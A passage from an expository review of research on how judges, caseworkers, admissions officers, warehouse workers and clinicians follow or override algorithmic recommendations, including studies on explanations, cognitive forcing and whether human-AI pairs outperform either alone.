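But the tool may forecast growing products badly, and then a merchant with the same figures could beat it. If merchants had overridden the tool only when they knew something useful, their overrides would not have caused a loss on average, so at least some must have had another cause.

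In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. The algorithm doesn't account for some items folding or compressing, so a worker holding a soft item can see that the order will fit into a smaller box. Sun and colleagues call such cases "information deviations".

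College advisors have less tangible information. At Georgia State University, a program flags students at risk of dropping out, and an advisor meets with them and decides what to suggest. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of this approach with 1,037 students. Five specially trained advisors recorded 5,269 meetings. For each meeting, they chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a schedule or seeking career counselling. They also wrote 1,888 free-text comments.

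Schechtman and colleagues tested whether an advisor's choice of intervention was related to later grades or staying enrolled among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. They found a relationship for five interventions, and from this they estimate that advisors plausibly used context the algorithm lacked in about two out of three interventions. The advisors' comments support this, since they often wrote about students' money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

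The word "plausibly" matters because the test could find a relationship even if advisors had no private information. It would do so if they recommended career counselling by tossing a coin and the counselling improved grades. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish that advisors targeted their help expertly. They also had no access to the historical risk scores, so they couldn't tell when an advisor had acted against one. The study is good evidence that advisors had information the algorithm lacked, but weaker evidence that this information improved the results. Graduation rates rose by 7% in the treatment group, but the trial compared a whole programme of intensive advising with ordinary advising.

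### Wanting something else

People with the same information as the model may still have different goals. Alibaba's original algorithm is designed to fill as much of each box as possible, but the workers have to do the packing, and they can save effort by taking a larger box, although this wastes space. Sun and colleagues attribute a second group of deviations to the difficulty of the instructions, which workers may be unable or unwilling to carry out exactly.

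Sun and colleagues then tested adherence-aware advice in a working business. Their algorithm predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. For the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

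The conflict can also be between two legitimate goals. In homelessness services, official policy often gives scarce places to the most vulnerable households. But services may judge caseworkers by how many households stay housed, which gives caseworkers a reason to choose the households that would benefit most. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who follows the official policy by default and can override it only a limited number of times, because places are scarce and managers will tolerate only so many overrides.

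In their model, two households compete for one place in each period. The gain from overriding is

$$\Delta=\max(0,\;I_{\text{less}}-I_{\text{more}}),$$

where $I_{\text{less}}$ is how much the place would improve the welfare of the less vulnerable household, and $I_{\text{more}}$ is the same for the more vulnerable one. The caseworker should override only if $\Delta$ exceeds the value of saving the override for later. With two periods left and one override, that value is the average gain she can expect in the final period, counting the cases with no gain. If the average is 0.5 and today's gain is 0.4, she should follow the recommendation although she thinks it is the worse choice. High adherence can therefore hide a great deal of disagreement.

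Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions, the best override rate depends on how evenly the gains are spread, not on their size. A caseworker should save her overrides for the cases with huge gains if there are only a few of them, and use her overrides early if most gains are similar.

In records from St. Louis, overrides towards a type of housing rose after recent departures freed places there. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though Pokharel and colleagues warn that staffing and intake schedules could produce this calendar pattern. They had to reconstruct the default rule from the data with decision trees, so an "override" in this study is a departure from the reconstructed rule, not necessarily from advice a caseworker saw.

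### Trusting the model too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that found each tendency. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperforms the human alternative. In a later study, they reduced this aversion by giving people some control over the output. By contrast, Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

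Explanations and wording can also change how much people trust advice, but a person may misjudge a machine even when the display is neutral. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) prove in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* that someone with no prejudice against a machine may keep overriding it forever.

De Véricourt and Gurkan's model can describe a doctor who sees one patient after another and uses her own opinion and a machine's recommendation to decide whether to perform a biopsy. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, so she makes the best choice for each patient given her current belief about it. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she performs the biopsy. Otherwise, her belief stays the same. They call this *verification bias*.

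Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer and that the two possible machines perform as follows, with invented numbers:

| | Better machine | Worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a biopsy when there is cancer | 90% | 70% |
| Recommends a biopsy when there is none | 10% | 20% |

If a biopsy the machine recommended finds cancer, the doctor multiplies her odds that the machine is the better one by $0.9/0.7$, or about 1.29. If the biopsy finds nothing, she multiplies them by $0.1/0.2$, which halves them.

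Suppose the machine really is better and the doctor has come to trust it. For 1,000 patients, it recommends 180 biopsies, and 90 find cancer. Her trust falls because a biopsy that finds nothing counts against the machine much more than one that finds cancer counts in its favour. Most of the evidence in its favour comes from the 810 healthy patients it correctly spared, compared with 720 for a worse machine, but she never checks those patients.

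Eventually the doctor goes back to her own judgement and performs biopsies on the patients she suspects. The machine would have advised against some of these biopsies, and the results show her that it was often right. Her trust recovers, she starts following the machine again, and the cycle repeats.

While she is following the machine, the average change in the logarithm of her odds, per patient, is

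$$p\,\alpha_B\log\frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_W}+(1-p)\,\phi_B\log\frac{\phi_B}{\phi_W}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of patients with cancer, $\alpha$ is how often a machine recommends a biopsy when there is cancer, and $\phi$ is how often it recommends one when there is no cancer. $B$ and $W$ stand for the better and worse machines. With the numbers above, the expression is negative when fewer than about 23% of patients have cancer, and her belief then swings back and forth forever. If cancer is more common than that, she eventually learns that the machine is better.

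The opposite failure requires a more common condition. Suppose that half of all patients need an operation, that surgeons operate only if the need is more likely than not, and that the machine is worse than the surgeon at judging who needs one. A surgeon who follows the machine performs 450 operations per 1,000 patients, of which 350 are justified. On average, these results raise her trust in the machine. A lucky start can therefore convince her permanently that it is better than she is, although an unlucky start would show her that it is worse.

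Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call the person in this model rational, which is nearly right. The doctor learns nothing from patients she doesn't biopsy, but a perfect reasoner would notice how often the machine recommends a biopsy. The better machine recommends one for 180 patients in 1,000 and the worse machine for 250, so a doctor who counted carefully could tell them apart. Few doctors keep such a count, and a hospital could help by keeping one or by following up the patients who had no biopsy.

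ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where the theorem's two authors work, concludes that systematic overriding need not come from algorithm aversion. The theorem doesn't show how many real overrides occur without such aversion, but it does mean that a high override rate is poor evidence of it.

### The cost of a visible mistake

Who gets blamed also depends on which outcomes people can see. A defendant released on bail may commit a crime, but nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have done so. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible, which may push people towards harshness. A judge who fears for her reputation could detain someone she believes is low-risk.

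*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a setting where this fear could be separated from information about risk. From March 2011, Kentucky officials used a checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24 points, and they could tell the judge by phone whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended "lenient bail" (release without having to post money) for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

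In Albright's model, a judge chooses lenient bail when

$$\Pr(\text{misconduct})\times c_{\text{mistake}}\;\le\;\Pr(\text{detention})\times c_{\text{detention}}.$$

The left side is the chance that a released defendant offends or misses court, multiplied by how bad that would be for the judge ($c_{\text{mistake}}$). The right side is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, multiplied by how bad detention is for the judge. If recommendations only provide information, the new law should have had no effect, because judges already knew the risk levels. But if a judge can share the blame with the legislature, $c_{\text{mistake}}$ falls, and lenient bail should become more common, but only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

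Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the law. Relative to high-risk cases, lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants and by about 40% for those just below the high-risk threshold of 14 points.

These figures could partly reflect the effect of information, because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes an increase of 30–40% in marginal cases to the recommendation alone. She also examined people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for an algorithm to identify these defendants as low-risk, yet lenient bail rose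 by about 15 percentage points.

The results show that judges hadn't simply learned more about risk, but they don't measure blame directly, so other explanations remain possible. Some judges may have felt a duty to respect the legislature's wishes or disliked having to give a reason. The state was also clearly asking for change, since it recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases and judges had been setting it in only 32%. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend lenient bail only below 4 points. Lee and colleagues also note that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

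Albright supports the blame explanation with anecdotes. Judges in New York routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime, people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

### When advice changes what a person wants

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe how a recommendation can change people's preferences as well as their beliefs. In their model, a judge suffers an extra loss when she goes against the advice and is wrong. The reason could be practical, such as an audit, or psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure both from the recommended action.

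| | Releases someone who offends | Jails someone who would not have offended |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to society | $c_{II}$ | $c_I$ |
| Cost to the judge after advice to jail | $c_{II}+\Delta_{II}$ | $c_I$ |
| Cost to the judge after advice to release | $c_{II}$ | $c_I+\Delta_I$ |

Suppose a correct decision carries no loss, jailing a defendant who would not offend carries a loss of $c_I$, and releasing one who would offend carries a loss of $c_{II}$. To minimise the expected loss to society, the judge should release a defendant if the risk of an offence is at most $c_I/(c_I+c_{II})$. But the judge bears an extra loss when she goes against the recommendation and is wrong: $\Delta_I$ for jailing and $\Delta_{II}$ for releasing. Her own limit therefore drops to $c_I/(c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_{II})$ after advice to jail and rises to $(c_I+\Delta_I)/(c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_I)$ after advice to release.

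For example, let $c_I$ be 1 and $c_{II}$ be 4, so that the best limit is 20%. If defying advice to jail adds a penalty $\Delta_{II}$ of 5, the judge's limit drops to 10%. Suppose the algorithm recommends jail, but the defendant answers her questions well, and she takes both into account and puts the risk at 15%. For society, the expected loss is $0.15\times4=0.60$ from release and $0.85\times1=0.85$ from jail, so release is better. But her own expected loss from release is $0.15\times9=1.35$, which is more than 0.85, so she sends the defendant to jail. Her 15% estimate already includes the information in the recommendation, so the extra penalty alone changes her decision.

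In this example, the main reason for having a judge is that she can use private information, but she doesn't use it because she would personally lose by doing so. An observer who saw only her decision might attribute it to automation bias, although she doesn't believe the advice is right.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if people are reluctant to overrule a certain recommendation, the algorithm should give it less often. They also suggest sometimes giving no recommendation, or even withholding the risk score, when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. This loses some information, but it leaves the judge free to use her own information in the cases where it matters most.

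Their loss table doesn't fully explain Kentucky. In the table, advice to release adds a penalty only for wrongly jailing someone, and that mistake is invisible, so judges would have to feel the penalty privately. Albright's explanation is that the advice lowers the penalty for a bad release, $c_{II}$, a reduction the table doesn't include. If the advice cut $c_{II}$ from 4 to 3, the judge's limit would rise from 20% to 25%.

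Elections provide another test, because they change how much a judge has to lose while the algorithm stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Judges' private information and trust in the algorithm are unlikely to change with the electoral calendar, so the result strongly suggests that the judges were responding to what they personally stood to lose.

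The judges may not have been responding to the recommendation itself. Detention is also the harsher choice, and a judge who became more cautious before an election might detain more high-risk defendants even without advice. Either way, pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that such public scrutiny won't lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

### Why admissions officers barely responded

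Lee and colleagues found a very different response in a field experiment at a selective US university. They trained two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted, one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For those applicants, the gap averaged about two points. The researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each application.

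Seeing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.21$). Larger gaps between the scores didn't produce consistently larger effects. For instance, when the second model gave the higher score, showing that score raised the chance of admission by 3.7 percentage points for gaps of four but lowered it by 4.7 percentage points for gaps of five.

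The effect is small in absolute terms, but very few applicants got in. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.0% when they saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. That is a relative increase of about 10%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a little over 25%. An average effect as large as Kentucky's 30–40% is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

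The admissions scores carried no recommended action, which is one likely reason for the difference. The university presented them as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. An officer who admitted an applicant with a score of 3 was not going against any advice, so the extra penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model would not apply. Kentucky fits this explanation well, because judges there already had risk levels and changed their decisions when the state added a recommendation. But McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people may treat a score itself as a recommendation, as when a doctor takes a high risk score as advice to order a test.

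The officers also had less to learn from the score. The models predicted the university's own past decisions, mostly from material the officers could read themselves, and lacked the recommendation letters that the officers had. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, decided within minutes after a phone call. Admissions officers probably also have less to fear from a visible mistake. There is no single correct answer to whether a student should get in, and a student who struggles is unlikely to cause the public anger that follows a violent crime by someone on bail.

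Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers ignored the scores or discounted only small differences between them. If the university presented the scores differently, officers who had ignored them might start paying attention, but officers who had learned to discount small differences might keep doing so.

Studies of other courts suggest that the recommended action is only part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues' review reports that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial, giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. The courts differ in too many ways for these studies to show which feature matters. A more direct test would give the same officers or judges identical scores and randomly add a recommended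 action to some of the scores.

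## How the form of the advice changes the decision

Most experiments on how the display affects doctors' decisions have varied the explanation that comes with the advice.

### The antidepressant experiment

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians in the United States, nearly all of them in psychiatry, to each choose antidepressants for invented patients in 17 online cases. Five cases came without advice. The other 12 came with a recommendation that the researchers had made up to look like the output of a machine-learning model. Eight of the 12 recommended a good drug and four a poor one.

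For each patient, five experts in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and each drug's most common rating became its score. A clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs she chose.

The recommendations came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. A *placebo* explanation said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A *feature-based* explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. A *heuristic-based* explanation gave prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia.

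| Explanation | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. The simulated model would have scored 0.667 by itself, because the researchers had made two thirds of its recommendations correct.

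Advice made no difference to accuracy on average because its effects cancelled out. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 0.058, while correct advice raised it by 0.027, which was not significant. If we take both figures at face value, advice has to be correct about 68% of the time to break even, which is almost exactly the share that was correct in the study. If 90% of the advice were correct, average accuracy would be about 0.376, a small improvement. But clinicians might respond differently to a model they knew to be that good. Jacobs and colleagues labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how far to trust any of them.

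Most clinicians stuck with their own choices. Those who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar". The more familiar clinicians were also more confident and rated the advice more useful, but their choices were slightly less accurate.

Low scores may partly reflect ordinary disagreement with the experts about which drug to try next, rather than poor care. The experts all came from the northeastern United States, and a typical participant had been prescribing antidepressants for ten years.

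### Does reasoning make doctors defer to wrong advice?

Gilbert and colleagues cite this experiment for their claim about "a paragraph of reasoning" and wrong advice, but the results don't establish it.

The significant result compares wrong advice plus a feature-based explanation (0.262) with no advice (0.357), so it combines the effect of the wrong advice with the effect of the explanation. Comparing 0.262 with the score for wrong advice and no explanation (0.298) isolates the effect of the explanation. That difference of 0.036 is only about one standard error, judging from the published confidence intervals and treating the two groups of answers as independent. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of 0.10 to a gain of 0.03.

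When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored slightly higher with either of the other explanations, placebo or heuristic-based, than with none, but Jacobs and colleagues report no significant differences among these conditions. The average score across all three kinds of explanation was 0.300, almost the same as the 0.298 without one.

The feature-based explanation was a short list of facts, so "a paragraph of reasoning" describes it poorly. The prescribing rules come closer to reasoning, and clinicians who saw them alongside wrong advice had the highest accuracy of the four groups. Accuracy measures deference only indirectly, since a clinician who rejects the recommended drug can still lower her score by choosing another bad one.

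Jacobs and colleagues say in their discussion that explanations can make overreliance worse, which may have encouraged the stronger reading. The safer conclusion is that wrong advice made decisions worse and explanations didn't prevent it. Nagendran and colleagues draw that narrower conclusion in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, writing that explanations in a psychiatric-medication study, apparently this one, gave no "rescue" from poor advice.

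Gilbert and colleagues' claim may still be true of other kinds of explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that language models wrote as paragraphs of reasoning. People relied on the AI's prediction more often when they saw an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. These results fit the claim much better than the antidepressant results do, although the split between right and wrong predictions came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

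### Following half of a recommendation

In sepsis treatment, no panel can say with confidence which dose was best, so researchers mostly measure how doctors respond to advice and can't say whether the doctors' decisions improved.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician, the sepsis system trained on old intensive-care records, and tested it with 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real records. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed from what most past clinicians had done.

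The first patient came without advice, and the second came with only a text recommendation. The third came with a text recommendation and a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the system's assessment of the patient. The fourth also came with a text recommendation, but its chart ranked five possible treatments by estimated value and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each one.

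The participants could increase, reduce or leave unchanged the patient's fluids and vasopressors. Their choices matched the system's advice on both treatments about 42% of the time under each of the three displays, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. With only 24 decisions per display, the difference is about ten matches against eight. The experiment was far too small to show that the display, or even the advice itself, changed how often participants' choices matched the advice.

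The recordings of clinicians thinking aloud were more informative. Seven participants ignored the advice throughout, three either accepted or rejected it whole, and two followed some part of it every time. The other 12 took some parts of a recommendation and left others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call *negotiating*. In 14 of their 36 decisions with advice, they followed it for one treatment but not for the other. One participant agreed to start vasopressors, then noticed the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some as well. Another accepted the general plan but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours before deciding on vasopressors.

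The mixture formula assumes that a doctor either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway, so it does not account for negotiation, in which she follows only part of the advice. The AI Clinician estimates the value of a pair of doses, one of five fluid levels combined with one of five vasopressor levels. A doctor who accepts only one of the two recommended doses may give a pair that neither the system nor her usual practice would have chosen, and the old records may contain too few similar cases to estimate its value. A hospital that logs only "accepted" or "rejected" would not record these partial decisions.

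Some of the resistance came from the recommendations themselves. The system's third fluid level was 75 millilitres over four hours, and one doctor compared giving so little to "sprinkling water on her". Several participants would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours, because they would normally check an unstable patient after an hour or two. A model with different dose levels and shorter intervals might solve these problems, but a better explanation wouldn't.

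The chart of measurements showed why the system had grouped the patient with certain others, but not why it recommended a particular dose for that group. A doctor who wants to check a recommendation needs an explanation of the dose. One participant couldn't see why a low level of urea in the blood should favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

### What explanations added to sepsis advice

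*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, by Nagendran and colleagues, reports a larger experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors each set doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation alone, or one with a chart of the most important measurements.

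When doctors saw the AI's recommendation, the fluid doses they prescribed differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from the doses doctors chose without advice. When they also saw the explanation, the average difference was 85. For vasopressors, the average difference was the same with and without the explanation. The advice clearly changed prescriptions, but the explanation had no measurable additional effect. These figures count changes in either direction, so by themselves they don't show that doctors moved towards the recommended dose.

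Explanations can help doctors catch errors only if doctors use them. In this experiment, doctors spent an average of 79 seconds on a case with AI advice alone and 83 seconds when the advice came with an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some doctors also said the measurements in the chart made no physiological sense to them. This is a problem for designers, because a model that finds patterns doctors don't know about will tend to produce explanations that doctors find implausible.

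*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking data from 19 of the 38 doctors in the intensive-care simulation described earlier (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*) to study where they looked. The doctors examined a mannequin, set their doses, and then saw an AI recommendation on a large screen with four explanations beside it. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both drugs.

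Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. They also looked slightly more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, averaging 94 fixations compared with 75, but this difference was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to "rescue" doctors from unsafe advice.

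The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. Every doctor saw explanations, so we don't know how often they would have accepted unsafe advice without them. Attention to the explanations rose by 25%, from 75 to 94, and the sample was too small to rule out a real increase. The explanations were unlikely to help doctors catch unsafe advice in any case, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Doctors usually recognised the danger anyway. In the full simulation, they said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically.

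In all of these studies, doctors' opinions of a display were a poor guide to how they used it. In the prescribing experiment, doctors' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. In the eye-tracking study, doctors didn't look longest at the explanations they rated highest. Sivaraman and colleagues' participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements, but they agreed with it no more often. A hospital that chose its interface by surveying doctors could easily pick one they like that doesn't affect what they prescribe.

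### The evidence on explanations in 2026

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI means explainable AI), combined results from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help, but the advice alone might have produced that gain. When Haag compared explained advice with unexplained advice, across 7,706 participants, the explanations added a small benefit.

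The true benefit may be smaller still, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Haag also found no significant difference between three common kinds of explanation: those that show which inputs mattered, those that give similar examples, and those that show how the inputs would have to differ to change the prediction. The small average gain probably combines helpful and harmful cases, since some individual studies found that explanations made people less accurate.

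*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues tested different kinds of explanation. People without special expertise classified cases using either a table of facts or a short text. Showing them similar examples was the only kind of help that improved their overall performance. Highlighting the important inputs gave better results than no AI advice on the text task but worse results on the table task. A designer who had tested highlighting only on the text task would have been wrong about its effect on the table task.

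Language models make the problem harder because they can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that wrong arguments of this kind may hide the AI's errors. Older charts of measurements were calculated from the model, so a strange chart could give a doctor some reason for doubt.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates the appeal of an adviser's reasons from the appeal of its recommendation. In the experiment, 121 people answered a questionnaire about their values and then considered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended what the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second made the same recommendation but gave reasons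 the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's main values but recommended the opposite choice.

When choosing which adviser they would want to ask, people picked the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. Perhaps they wanted to hear a case against their own inclination, as long as it appealed to something they cared about. The preference disappeared when they chose advisers for new tasks. They also became less willing to use any adviser as its role grew. They rejected all three in 12% of choices for consultation, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf.

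The experiment measured which adviser people would choose and didn't require anyone to follow the advice. The dilemmas also had no correct answers, so the results can't show whether appealing reasons lead people into mistakes. But they suggest why adding reasons to a recommendation could be risky. If a system learned to argue from a doctor's own priorities, she might consider its advice more seriously whether or not the dose it recommended was right.

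### Changing when and whether advice appears

Explanations leave the checking to the doctor. Other designs, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*, try to make her think before she accepts the advice. Still others limit the cases in which she sees it.

One such design has people decide before they see the advice. This gives them their own answer to compare with the system's and makes any disagreement obvious. Another makes people wait for the recommendation, which gives them time to start on the problem themselves. A third shows the advice only if they ask for it. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared all three with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. As a group, the three designs significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong advice. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful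 thinking.

The intensive-care simulation can't tell us whether deciding first works for doctors, because all 38 doctors did so and there was no comparison group. It does show that the method doesn't remove the influence of bad advice. The researchers measured influence as

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}},$$

which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. If the doctor on the invented ward had first written down 8 units, then seen the recommendation of 14 and ordered 10, the influence would be $2/6$, or about 0.33. In the simulation, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, even though doctors said they would stop most of the unsafe ones. A doctor can reject an extreme dose and still end up closer to it than she began.

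Forced pauses have drawbacks that a laboratory experiment may miss. A half-minute wait is harmless when someone is choosing an antidepressant, but it could be harmful in an emergency, and a nurse on a busy ward may find a way around it. A hospital could limit the pause to cases where the recommended dose is unusual or far from the doctor's own.

Showing uncertainty can tell doctors which recommendations deserve a closer look, but only if the system is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. In the antidepressant experiment, the top recommendation always came with a predicted chance of 70–80% that the patient would stay on the drug, so doctors couldn't tell from the number that the advice was bad. Sivaraman and colleagues' ranking of five treatments represented uncertainty more accurately, because the AI Clinician often gives several treatments almost the same value. Seeing the ranking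 didn't noticeably change how often clinicians agreed with the top recommendation. Clinicians also rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the ranking than when they had no advice. They may have been thinking more carefully, or may just have had more to read.

A system can also withhold advice that is likely to do harm, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggested for uncertain predictions. The antidepressant results can be used to roughly estimate how likely a recommendation should be to be correct before the system shows it. Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice, so if they followed every recommendation, showing one would raise their average score whenever its chance of being correct was above about 36%. Real clinicians don't follow every recommendation, and for them the threshold is the break-even point of about 68%. Showing them a recommendation with a 50% chance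 of being correct would make their decisions slightly worse, even though the recommendation is better than their own choices.

These limits are imprecise, since the estimated gain from correct advice could be due to chance. Once doctors realise that the system withholds advice when its confidence is low, they may take missing advice as a sign of a difficult case and put more trust in the advice that does appear.

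No single design suits every person and every case, so some researchers use reinforcement learning to choose what kind of help to give. The action is what to show the person, such as a recommendation, an explanation without a recommendation, or nothing. The state can include the person's past answers and the AI's uncertainty about the current case, and the reward can be a correct final decision. This design accounts for how people respond to the help, whereas the dosing systems assumed doctors would carry out every recommendation.

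In 2024, Buçinca and colleagues trained such policies on records of earlier interactions and tested them in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Policies trained to improve accuracy led to significantly more accurate decisions than the other kinds of support. Policies trained to help people learn the task produced a significant improvement only some of the time.

This is the most promising measured result among these remedies, but it would be hard to reproduce in intensive care. The reward depends on knowing which decisions were correct, and nobody knows that for sepsis. Survival could be used instead, but it is known only later and depends on much more than one dose. Doctors' agreement with the model would be far easier to record, but a system rewarded for agreement would learn to show whatever makes doctors agree, including a persuasive explanation for a wrong dose.

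## Whether people with models do better than either alone

A doctor can make more accurate decisions with a model's advice and still be less accurate than the model. When there are only two possible answers, counting her overrides shows why.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person overrides it in 30. Overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, and overriding a right answer always produces the wrong one. If 8 of the overrides fix errors and 22 spoil correct answers, the pair is right in $80+8-22=66$ cases. In general,

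$$A_{\text{pair}}=A_{\text{model}}+o\,(2q-1),$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $o$ is the share of cases the person overrides, and $q$ is the share of those overrides that fall on errors. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them fall on errors. In the example, $q$ is $8/30$, or 27%.

This person has some ability to spot errors: 8 of her 30 overrides fell on errors, compared with about 6 if she had chosen the cases at random. But doing slightly better than chance isn't enough to improve on the model's results, and the more accurate the model is, the further above chance a person has to be. When a model is right 95 times in 100, only 5% of random overrides fall on errors, so a person has to do ten times better than chance to fix as many errors as they introduce.

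The threshold is higher than half when there are more than two options, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. It also changes when some mistakes matter more than others. If fixing an error does $b$ units of good and spoiling a correct answer does $c$ units of harm, overrides help when $q>c/(b+c)$. When $b$ is four times as large as $c$, the threshold is 20%, and the 8 errors fixed by the same 30 overrides outweigh the 22 correct answers spoiled ($8\times4=32$ against 22).

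*Complementarity* means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. If the person in the example would have been right in 60 cases without the model, the pair's 66 is better than her 60 but worse than the model's 80. A hospital that can't legally let software prescribe needs to compare 66 with 60, while anyone deciding whether to automate the choice should also compare 66 with 80.

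### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so there were 370 effect sizes, each expressed as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
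|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
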